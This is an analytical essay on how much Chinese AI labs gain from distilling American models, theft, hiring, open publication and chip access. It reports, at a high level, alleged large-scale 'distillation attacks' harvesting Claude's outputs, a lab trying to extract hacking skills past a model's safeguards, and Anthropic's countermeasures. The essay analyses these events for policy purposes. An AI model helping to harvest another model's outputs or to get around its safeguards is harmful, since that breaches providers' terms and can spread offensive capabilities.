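Partway through a sentence, the stronger model, the *teacher*, might give the next word a 70 percent chance of being "so", 20 percent "thus" and 10 percent "hence". A weaker model, the *student*, could learn all three probabilities at once if its trainers had them, but outsiders usually see only the word the teacher happened to pick.

Training on the picked words still works. For each token of the teacher's answer, the training program computes a penalty,

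penalty = −log(probability that the student gave to the teacher's token)

and adjusts the student's weights to make the average penalty smaller. If the student met the same half-sentence thousands of times, it would see "so" in about 70 percent of cases, and its average penalty would be lowest when its own probabilities were also 70, 20 and 10 percent. The answers therefore contain the same information as the list, but spread thinly. After 100 examples, the observed share of "so" would typically still be off by four or five percentage points. In practice almost no half-sentence comes up twice, so the student has to generalise from similar ones.

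Where a program can check the answers, the lab can also discard the wrong ones, so a teacher that solves only 60 percent of the problems still supplies correct examples. This is one way a student can overtake its teacher. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects article by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was ahead of Opus, normally the stronger model, and attributes much of that lead to training on Opus's outputs. However, Anthropic owned both models and could use unreleased versions.

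A teacher model can also clean up old training data or write practice problems. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly harmless data processing of this kind.

Skills transfer best when the text shows all of the work. When a written solution to a mathematics problem shows every step, the student model can learn to take the same steps. If the teacher model hides its reasoning and prints only the result, the student has no steps to learn from. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a post from the summer of 2026, says data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. This explains why OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, and probably why Google stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models.

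Factual knowledge transfers less well, because the student model learns only the facts that appear in the answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall.

A student model trained only on a teacher's successful attempts hasn't learned how to recover from its own mistakes, which is a problem on long tasks. If it goes wrong on 2 percent of steps and never recovers, it will finish a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. Examples can teach it how to call a tool or lay out a plan, but it needs practice to become reliable.

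The gain also depends on what the lab already has. Lambert expects it to be largest when a lab enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A few good answers can then get the student model started, and the lab would otherwise have to pay experts to write them. In fields where the student is already good, new data can make it worse, for reasons that researchers often can't predict. Lambert also reports that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, had great trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better.

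### The accusations and the replies

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek sought reasoning on many subjects and had Claude grade answers. Anthropic also said that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

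Anthropic then attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to people affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter of 10 June that Reuters saw and Euronext (2026) carries. By September Anthropic was alleging far more, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
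|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given by Infobae |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, June to July |

The increase could mean that the labs were distilling much more, that Anthropic had become better at detecting it, or both. Not every exchange was necessarily used as training data. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that some requests to Moonshot's Kimi models were secretly passed on to Claude. If so, those exchanges served at least partly to answer Moonshot's users.

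The US government has made similar claims. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

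The claim about Fable is the hardest to believe, at least if it means that Fable was an important teacher for K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. Within days it shut off access for everyone because the Commerce Department had placed the model under export controls, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) dates the model's public availability from 1 July, presumably when access resumed, and reports doubts that Moonshot could have distilled it on a large scale in the 15 days before K3's release. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher.

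Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in his interview with Froman that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes rather like Fable. That is decent evidence that K3 learned from some Claude model, but not necessarily Fable, since models from one company may well write alike. Some of the resemblance could also have come from web pages that contain Claude's answers. Epoch AI mentions attempts to infer which models' outputs a model was trained on from the words it uses unusually often. These suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give them, partly because people have made similar suggestions about Anthropic's models and DeepSeek's data.

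The accusers have something to gain. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on chip exports. In its February post, it argues that people wrongly take the labs' fast progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress came from American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on the dispute with Alibaba in June, when investors were looking ahead to a stock market listing and had reason to ask how easily rivals could copy Anthropic's products. The officials were considering sanctions. But Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue from distillers, and others have made the same charge. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

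The companies have mostly said little. DeepSeek denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs, but none of the three labs accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba didn't immediately reply to Reuters in June. The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the American claims lacked any evidence and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers who defended Moonshot also complained about the lack of evidence. The ministry's point about timing weakens the claim that K3 copied Fable, but not the case for copying from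 older models, which had been available for months.

The ministry also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, a claim that has some support. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model. This was lawful because Moonshot had released K2.5 with open weights. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the Americans of double standards, noting that Stanford and Berkeley researchers built early chatbots from the outputs of OpenAI's models and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These arguments are about fairness and don't show how much the Chinese labs gained.

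The Fudan scholars think Americans exaggerate the importance of distillation, yet they expect restrictions to raise the cost of the late stages of training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data in the short term. That prediction deserves some weight because it goes against their argument. Anthropic's policy paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese labs avoid building their own data operations. Chinese labs very likely distilled American models on a large scale. But even Wildeford and Bearman, who want the US government to sanction those responsible, call the amount of capability that distillation transfers "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

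### How much compute it saves

The clearest evidence on this kind of training comes from a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens, to teach R1's skills to smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

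| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is only 4.5 points behind R1 on MATH but more than 20 points behind on the other two tests. R1 scores near the maximum on MATH, so that test can't measure much of what the student failed to learn. The smallest model's 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond is only 8.8 points above the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

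The table also understates the size gap between R1 and its largest student, Qwen 32B, because it counts only the parameters that R1 uses for each token. In total, R1 has about 21 times as many parameters as Qwen 32B. This may help explain why even Qwen 32B scored more than nine points below R1 on the science questions, which require knowledge as well as reasoning.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the Qwen models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. But these tests favor distillation. The results would also overstate what a Chinese lab could learn from Claude's written answers if the experiment used the teacher model's full probabilities, as Epoch AI says in one note. In another note, it describes the data as 800,000 examples of a few thousand tokens each, which sounds more like training on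 written answers.

For broader skills, Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation gives a several-fold but probably less than tenfold saving, based on looser comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit. OpenAI's mini models may be several times smaller than the models behind them, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do considerably worse on some other tests.

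Losing a saving of that kind delays a lab once but doesn't slow it permanently. A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would fall one year behind if it lost a fourfold saving, and would then advance at its old speed. Two years' progress would take three years, a slowdown factor of 1.5, and five years' progress would take six, a factor of 1.2. The loss would be worse if each new American model had skills that the lab couldn't produce at any reasonable cost, because the lab would then be delayed again with every generation.

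### What millions of answers can and cannot do

Lambert has helped build Olmo at the Allen Institute for AI, so he knows this kind of training firsthand. He also belongs to a community that relies on other people's models and might suffer from a crackdown. He considers DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model like V4. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and gets a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of example answers, and he thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable.

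On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. This doesn't show that Alibaba gained ten times as much as Moonshot and MiniMax together, because past some point, more answers to similar questions improve a model little. Lambert says that collections of example answers have typically contained around a million prompts, and that finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. An agent may also need dozens of exchanges for a single task, so 151 million exchanges could represent far fewer complete examples.

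Training on example answers is also only the start of post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so a lab can't use Claude's attempts instead. Lambert notes that generating the model's own attempts accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute this stage needs, though. With GRPO, a model that answers a question 16 times learns nothing from it if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one will succeed on only 15 percent of such questions. If training on example answers first raises that chance to 20 percent, the figure is 97 percent, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further. A strong enough base model can learn without the examples, as R1-Zero did.

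A teacher model could also help during reinforcement learning by grading answers that no program can check, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do. Lambert doubts that this made much difference, because the number of exchanges was very small, such grading is unreliable, and a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use for it. His first two points are weaker now than they were in February, because Anthropic now alleges 12 million exchanges in a fortnight, although nobody has said how many involved grading.

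Lambert concludes that distillation isn't a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, and that it is becoming less important as reinforcement learning makes up more of that training. This is hard to reconcile with the federal agencies' description of distillation as the core of the labs' strategy. The agencies may know more than outsiders about how much output the labs collected, but that wouldn't show how much it improved the models. Lambert may underestimate uses of American models that don't produce training text. Anthropic's policy paper says that Chinese labs also use these models as tools in their own research, and losing a good programming assistant would slow all of a lab's work.

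Chinese labs that lost access to Claude could partly replace it with open-weight models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Lambert points out that open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers, and they may be easier to learn from because a lab can modify them. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 may have benefited from training on Claude's outputs, but cutting off access now wouldn't remove that benefit. However, these models would fall further behind the best American models as those improved.

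### What happened when access ended

American companies have restricted access to their models several times, and each restriction is a rough natural experiment. If Chinese labs depend heavily on the outputs of American models, their lag behind American labs should have grown afterwards.

In July 2024 OpenAI began to block software in China from using its models, which it had never officially offered there. By Epoch AI's count, China's lag had just peaked at 14 months. Six months after the block, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was then four months old. So the lag fell, but reasoning was an unusually easy advance to copy. Other American models also remained available in China, including Meta's open-weight Llama. The federal agencies also claim that DeepSeek distilled American models for V3 and R1. If it did, the block didn't stop distillation, so it can't show what stopping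 distillation would do.

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 has the same weakness. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and the new rule extended the ban to companies elsewhere that were mostly Chinese-owned. The lag was about eight months at the end of 2025 and four to eight months in 2026, so it shows no sign of a lasting increase. But all the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba came after the rule took effect, and by Anthropic's account, Chinese labs were getting more from Claude in the summer of 2026 than ever before.

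The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a better experiment, because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. Chinese labs knew the model existed and roughly what it could do, but they couldn't collect its answers. At the usual lag of six or seven months, a Chinese model should have matched it in October or November. A much longer wait would suggest that access to a model's outputs matters. The late-November estimate of China's lag doesn't settle this, because it compares GLM 5.3 with Opus 5.5, which was on general sale. The test is also complicated by Fable 5, a strong new model whose outputs the labs could train on from the summer.

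According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Fable 5 for GLM-5.3, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company. The US government's testing centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. If Anthropic's account is right, Zhipu made progress despite failing to distil these skills from Fable 5, which fits Lambert's remark that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. This doesn't show how Zhipu would have managed without any American model to learn from.

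The most promising experiment began only recently. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure refers to reasoning text. If the cut lasts, Chinese labs will have lost most of a resource they were using, which doesn't seem to have happened in 2024 or 2025.

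Even so, the effect will be hard to measure. Anthropic expects that it will always have to adapt the defences as people find new ways around them, and says it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to do so. Its figures cover its own platform, but the labs also use other providers. The labs keep the data they already have, so models that come out soon after the change may show little effect. The tighter rules on renting chips could also explain a growing lag.

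Comparing Chinese labs with one another would remove some of these problems, because a chip shortage should hurt labs that never distilled as well as those that did. The blog Interconnected predicts that the end of distillation would temporarily set back some labs, especially independent ones, and do less harm to big technology companies with plenty of their own data. If so, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu should fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance. But Anthropic names Alibaba as by far the heaviest user of Claude, so if Alibaba kept up its pace after losing access, that would be good evidence that distillation had mattered less than its accusers thought.

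## Theft, job changes and publication as sources of know-how

A Chinese lab that can no longer train on Claude's answers can still read American papers, download American open-weight models and hire people who have worked for American companies. Someone might also steal secrets for it. These sources differ in how long they stay useful.

### What each source gives a follower

Suppose a lab six months behind the leader steals the weights of the leader's newest model. It can immediately run a model as good as the leader's, but it still builds its own models with the same methods and chips as before, so it would have matched the stolen model in six months anyway. After that, the stolen model is out of date. Until then, the lab can learn more from it than from a chatbot's answers, which don't show the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word.

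Stolen weights would be much more useful to a thief if the model could do AI research, because the thief could use thousands of copies to develop its successor. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems increasingly taking over such research. It estimates that a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would share the same compute for their experiments. A thief with fewer chips than the leader would reach this limit sooner.

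Algorithmic secrets keep their value for longer, because a lab can use a better method in every later training run. Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, and each year it also steals a method that makes training twice as efficient, which together have the same effect as eightfold growth in compute. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, the lab gains three doublings a year with the thefts and two without them, a slowdown factor of 1.5. A single theft would put the lab half a year ahead of where it would have been, but wouldn't make its later progress any faster. That gain would last only until the lab would have found the method itself or read about it.

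A new employee knows her old company's methods as they were on the day she left. A year later, some of those methods may be public. Her judgement about which small experiments to trust stays useful for longer, and she can pass it on to colleagues by working with them.

Papers and open-weight models are lawful to use and become available to everyone at the same time. A Chinese lab that adopts a published method gets closer to an American company that has ignored it, but not to one that has also adopted it.

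### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of American AI know-how involving Chinese companies. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government described 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

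The secrets concerned Google's data centres. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. It mentions no model weights, training data or methods for training a better model.

A Chinese company would have had trouble using some of this. Blueprints for a chip are little use without a factory that can make it, and American rules stop the leading manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, from selling advanced chips to China. The software might have been more useful, but a company without Google's chips would have had to rewrite parts of it.

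Ding planned to use what he took. While still at Google, he founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large AI models. In November 2023 he circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The following month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. At an earlier stage of the case, Courthouse News reported Ding's argument that he never managed to disclose the secrets. Neither the Justice Department's account nor the press reports mention anyone building a supercomputer or a model from the stolen files.

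In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues had ties to China's government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors wanted nearly six years in prison, but the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

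Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested in it and on three related companies. It accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, wording that leaves open whether the company benefited. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

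Whether Ding's theft counts as espionage matters less for China's speed than it does for Ding. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, while theft of trade secrets doesn't. A Chinese lab could learn just as much from stolen files without its government's help. Whether the theft sped up Chinese AI depends on whether a lab used the files and what it built with them, which prosecutors didn't have to prove.

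### Other cases and the missing estimate

Other cases reported in the autumn of 2026 provide even less evidence about Chinese models. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Staff found it about two days after he allegedly installed it, according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. The engineer is a Saudi national, the published accusations don't mention China, and no court has yet tested them.

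In November Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a business associate. US officials suspect that she worked with Chinese intelligence, according to Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised national security, and began an internal investigation. If secrets did leak, they would more likely have concerned chips than language-model training.

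Some reports of theft are about distillation, which here means training on American models' answers. *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent, uses the phrase "trade secrets" for September's federal accusations of distillation. Counting these reports as a separate source of know-how would count the same gain twice.

**No public evidence seems to show how much theft has sped up the development of any Chinese model.** The Ding case proves that someone took valuable files, but not that a Chinese lab trained a better model with them. There also seems to be no confirmed case of a Chinese lab running weights stolen from an American company.

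Chinese labs may have gained much more from theft than anyone can show, because undetected spying leads to no court case and a company that discovers a leak may keep quiet about it. Historians could study East German espionage in detail only because the state collapsed and its files survived. Chinese labs may also have gained very little from theft, since they could learn so much lawfully.

The closest thing to an estimate is a guess in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The essay describes a Chinese strategy of smuggling chips and stealing American advances to stay one to two years behind instead of four to five, a difference of about three years. If that difference built up over a decade, China without the smuggling and theft would make seven years' progress in ten, a slowdown factor of about 1.4. If it built up over five years, the factor would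 be 2.5.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of theft alone, because they also include the effect of losing smuggled chips. The essay bases this part mostly on private conversations, and its gap of one to two years is longer than most measurements of China's lag. It also doesn't separate stolen ideas from ideas that spread lawfully.

The AI Futures Project thinks the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other because companies constantly take one another's methods. Leaks would explain the small gaps, but so would the fact that the companies read the same papers and often try the same ideas independently. The AI Futures Project also counts talking to a rival's model and reading its documentation as ways secrets leak, though neither requires spying.

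### Researchers who change jobs

Companies can also learn rivals' methods by hiring their staff. The AI Futures Project describes companies luring top researchers away with higher salaries and then questioning them about technical secrets. One prominent hire in China is Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. His move brought experience from a leading American lab to a Chinese one, but it doesn't show how much faster Tencent's models have improved as a result.

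Estimating the effect of such moves requires knowing how many Chinese researchers return from American AI companies each year, what they worked on there and which labs they join. The available statistics are much broader. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that Stanford researchers found an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States. That figure counts arrivals from all countries and doesn't show how many people left.

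If fewer Chinese researchers go to America, fewer can later bring American know-how back. But more of them will do their research in China, which should make Chinese labs better at finding methods on their own. Both changes make China less dependent on American know-how, so its slowdown factor should fall even if its present speed stays the same.

Extra researchers could speed up China's AI research substantially, though that might not make up for a large shortage of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. If every doubling in their number has the same proportional effect, each doubling makes research about 1.4 times as fast, and four times as many researchers would make it 1.9 times as fast. The Project nevertheless doubts that extra researchers would help China much. It supposes that China might eventually have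 two to four times as much talent as America, and concludes that this would barely matter next to America's advantage in compute.

### American papers and open models

Chinese labs have relied on American publications from the beginning, above all on Google's 2017 paper on the transformer.

The leading American companies have revealed much less about their research since 2017. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed little about how it built GPT-4 and o1. A ban on American publications would therefore slow Chinese labs less today than it would have in 2017, at least if it applied only to the leading companies.

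Researchers elsewhere still publish useful methods, such as Muon, the American optimizer that Moonshot adapted. Moonshot says Muon halved the compute needed for training, which would save about six months for a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year. The gain is partly due to Moonshot's own work, but it is a measured benefit from a lawful American source, and no one has published such a measurement for theft.

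Open-weight models let Chinese developers either copy a model's design and train their own weights or start from the finished weights. DeepSeek wrote in the paper on its first language model that the model largely followed the design of Meta's Llama. The 2024 work on Olympiad mathematics that came up in the replies to Campos relied on finished Llama weights.

Starting from Llama's finished weights saves the most compute, because Meta has already done the pre-training. Without them, a small lab would have had no large model to work with. But it still depended on Meta for its next base model, because a lab doesn't learn how to pre-train a large model by fine-tuning Llama.

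Chinese labs need American weights much less now. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba pre-train their own models, and nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese. If American companies stopped releasing weights, Chinese labs could build on one another's models. If Meta had never released Llama, the early Chinese models would probably have taken longer to develop, though nobody seems to have estimated how much longer.

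### The case for more secrecy

The argument for more secrecy is strongest for models that American companies haven't released. Chinese labs can't query them or train on their answers, so theft would give those labs something they couldn't get any other way. If such a model could do much of the work of AI research, stealing it could also help the thief build the next model.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but still stays three to six months behind through 2028, mainly because America has about five times as much compute. Theft doesn't close the gap in this scenario, but it could still help China stay that close with fewer chips. Both countries also rapidly tighten their security.

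It is hard for outsiders to judge how well American companies currently protect their models. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, on the basis of unspecified security reviews, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers, though a vulnerability isn't evidence that anyone has exploited it. Anthropic replied that RAND had done the reviews without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Anthropic also limits what it reveals about its defences, so RAND may have missed some of them.

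Security rules for AI labs needn't stop researchers from talking to one another, because few researchers need to copy a complete model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and Astral Codex Ten describes it as the strictest AI cybersecurity law in force. At a congressional hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute called for security standards for the leading labs.

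### What secrecy would cost

Ideas are harder to protect than model weights, because an engineer can't carry a large model's weights in her head but can remember that a certain method worked. To keep a method secret, a company has to restrict what its own researchers tell one another, which may lead them to repeat experiments that colleagues have already done. The AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if a company isolated them on a military base and banned their phones.

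Suppose strict security slows an American company's research by 10 percent, so that it makes 10.8 months' progress in a year instead of 12. Its lead over Chinese labs will grow only if the same measures reduce their progress by more than 1.2 months a year. If the leaks that the measures prevent account for less than a tenth of Chinese labs' progress, the American lead will shrink. Nobody knows what that share is, so strict security could leave the United States worse off.

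Much know-how would leak even if American labs tried to keep it secret. Chinese labs matched GPT-4 and o1 even though OpenAI had kept its methods to itself. Their success doesn't show how long they would have needed if OpenAI had kept the models themselves secret, but a company can't hide the abilities of a model it sells to millions of people.

American developers also benefit from Chinese openness, for example by using DeepSeek's GRPO and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Chinese labs stopped sharing their work in response to American secrecy, American developers that rely on open research would lose the most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably lose less, since they have enough compute to run many of the same experiments themselves. They already read Chinese papers while publishing little about their own training, so they may see no need for a more open exchange.

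## Export controls and the compute for independent research

A lab with plenty of chips can often rediscover a method that a rival keeps secret, because it can test many ideas. Chinese labs have fewer chips than the leading American ones, partly because the US government restricts what they can buy. The slowdown factor covers only the loss of know-how, but how much that loss would slow Chinese labs depends on how many chips they have.

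### Why a chip shortage makes secrecy more effective

Suppose adding a new skill to a model takes three months of work that extra chips can't speed up, such as writing code and preparing data. A lab that knows the right method also needs 3 units of compute, mostly for the final training run. A lab that has to find the method needs 15, because it has to run many experiments first. Either lab gets 5 units of compute a month when chips are plentiful and 1 when they are scarce.

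| Chips | Time if the lab knows the method | Time if it has to find it | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 3.6 months | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Scarce | 6 months | 18 months | 3 |

Without the know-how, a lab with plenty of chips takes 1.7 times as long, and a lab with few chips takes three times as long. A lab that loses both the know-how and most of its chips takes 18 months instead of 3.6, or five times as long. Each loss alone would make it take 1.7 times as long, so the combined slowdown is larger than the factor of 2.8 that comes from multiplying the two.

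The result depends on the three months of other work. If all of a lab's time went to waiting for compute, the lab would take five times as long without the know-how, no matter how many chips it had. A chip shortage raises the slowdown factor only because waiting for compute then takes up a larger share of the total time. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that compute is the main constraint even for a lab with a lot of it.

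A shortage also reduces experiment compute proportionally more than total compute. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and each trains a final model that takes 5. The leader has 95 units left for experiments and the follower has 5, so the leader has 19 times as much compute for experiments but only 10 times as much in total. If the follower settles for a smaller model that takes 2 units, the leader still has about 12 times as much left for experiments.

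### How large the compute gap is

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent even more. This comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much bigger than MiniMax or Zhipu.

The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about five times as many advanced AI chips as China, with about 75 percent of the world's total to China's 15 percent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Google alone had about 15 percent, as much as all of China, although it didn't use all of them for AI. OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

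China could narrow the compute gap between its leading lab and America's by pooling its chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts two thirds of its chips into one national project, which then has 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. Such a project would have much more compute for experiments than any Chinese lab has today, so it would lose less from American secrecy.

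MiniMax and Zhipu, like other AI labs, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They may already find many methods for themselves through these experiments, in which case they would lose less without American know-how. But they may instead need most of the experiments just to get borrowed methods working with their own data and chips, and it isn't possible to tell which is true from spending totals alone.

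A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 20 months behind if it used the same methods and its compute grew fourfold a year. The measured lag is only six or seven months, but American know-how needn't explain all of the 13-month or so difference. The best Chinese methods may be more efficient than American ones, and American labs may get less out of each extra chip because they use so many for experiments that fail.

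Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap, and cites research on companies in general to support this. The research found that when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rose by 2 or 3 percent. If that relationship held for a tenfold increase, the firm's value would rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor measure of AI progress, so the figure only suggests that firms gain much less from their rivals' research than the rivals spend on it.

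### The controls in December 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's Blackwell or newer Rubin chips. Nvidia asked permission to sell Blackwells in China, but the Trump administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

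Since January 2026 the US government has reviewed applications to sell China the H200, an older and weaker Nvidia chip, case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff, and a limit on shipments to China of half the number sold to American customers. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

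Few of these chips reached them. The Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips, so it has restricted imports of the H200. It let in the first deliveries in August, but companies had to keep most of their allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

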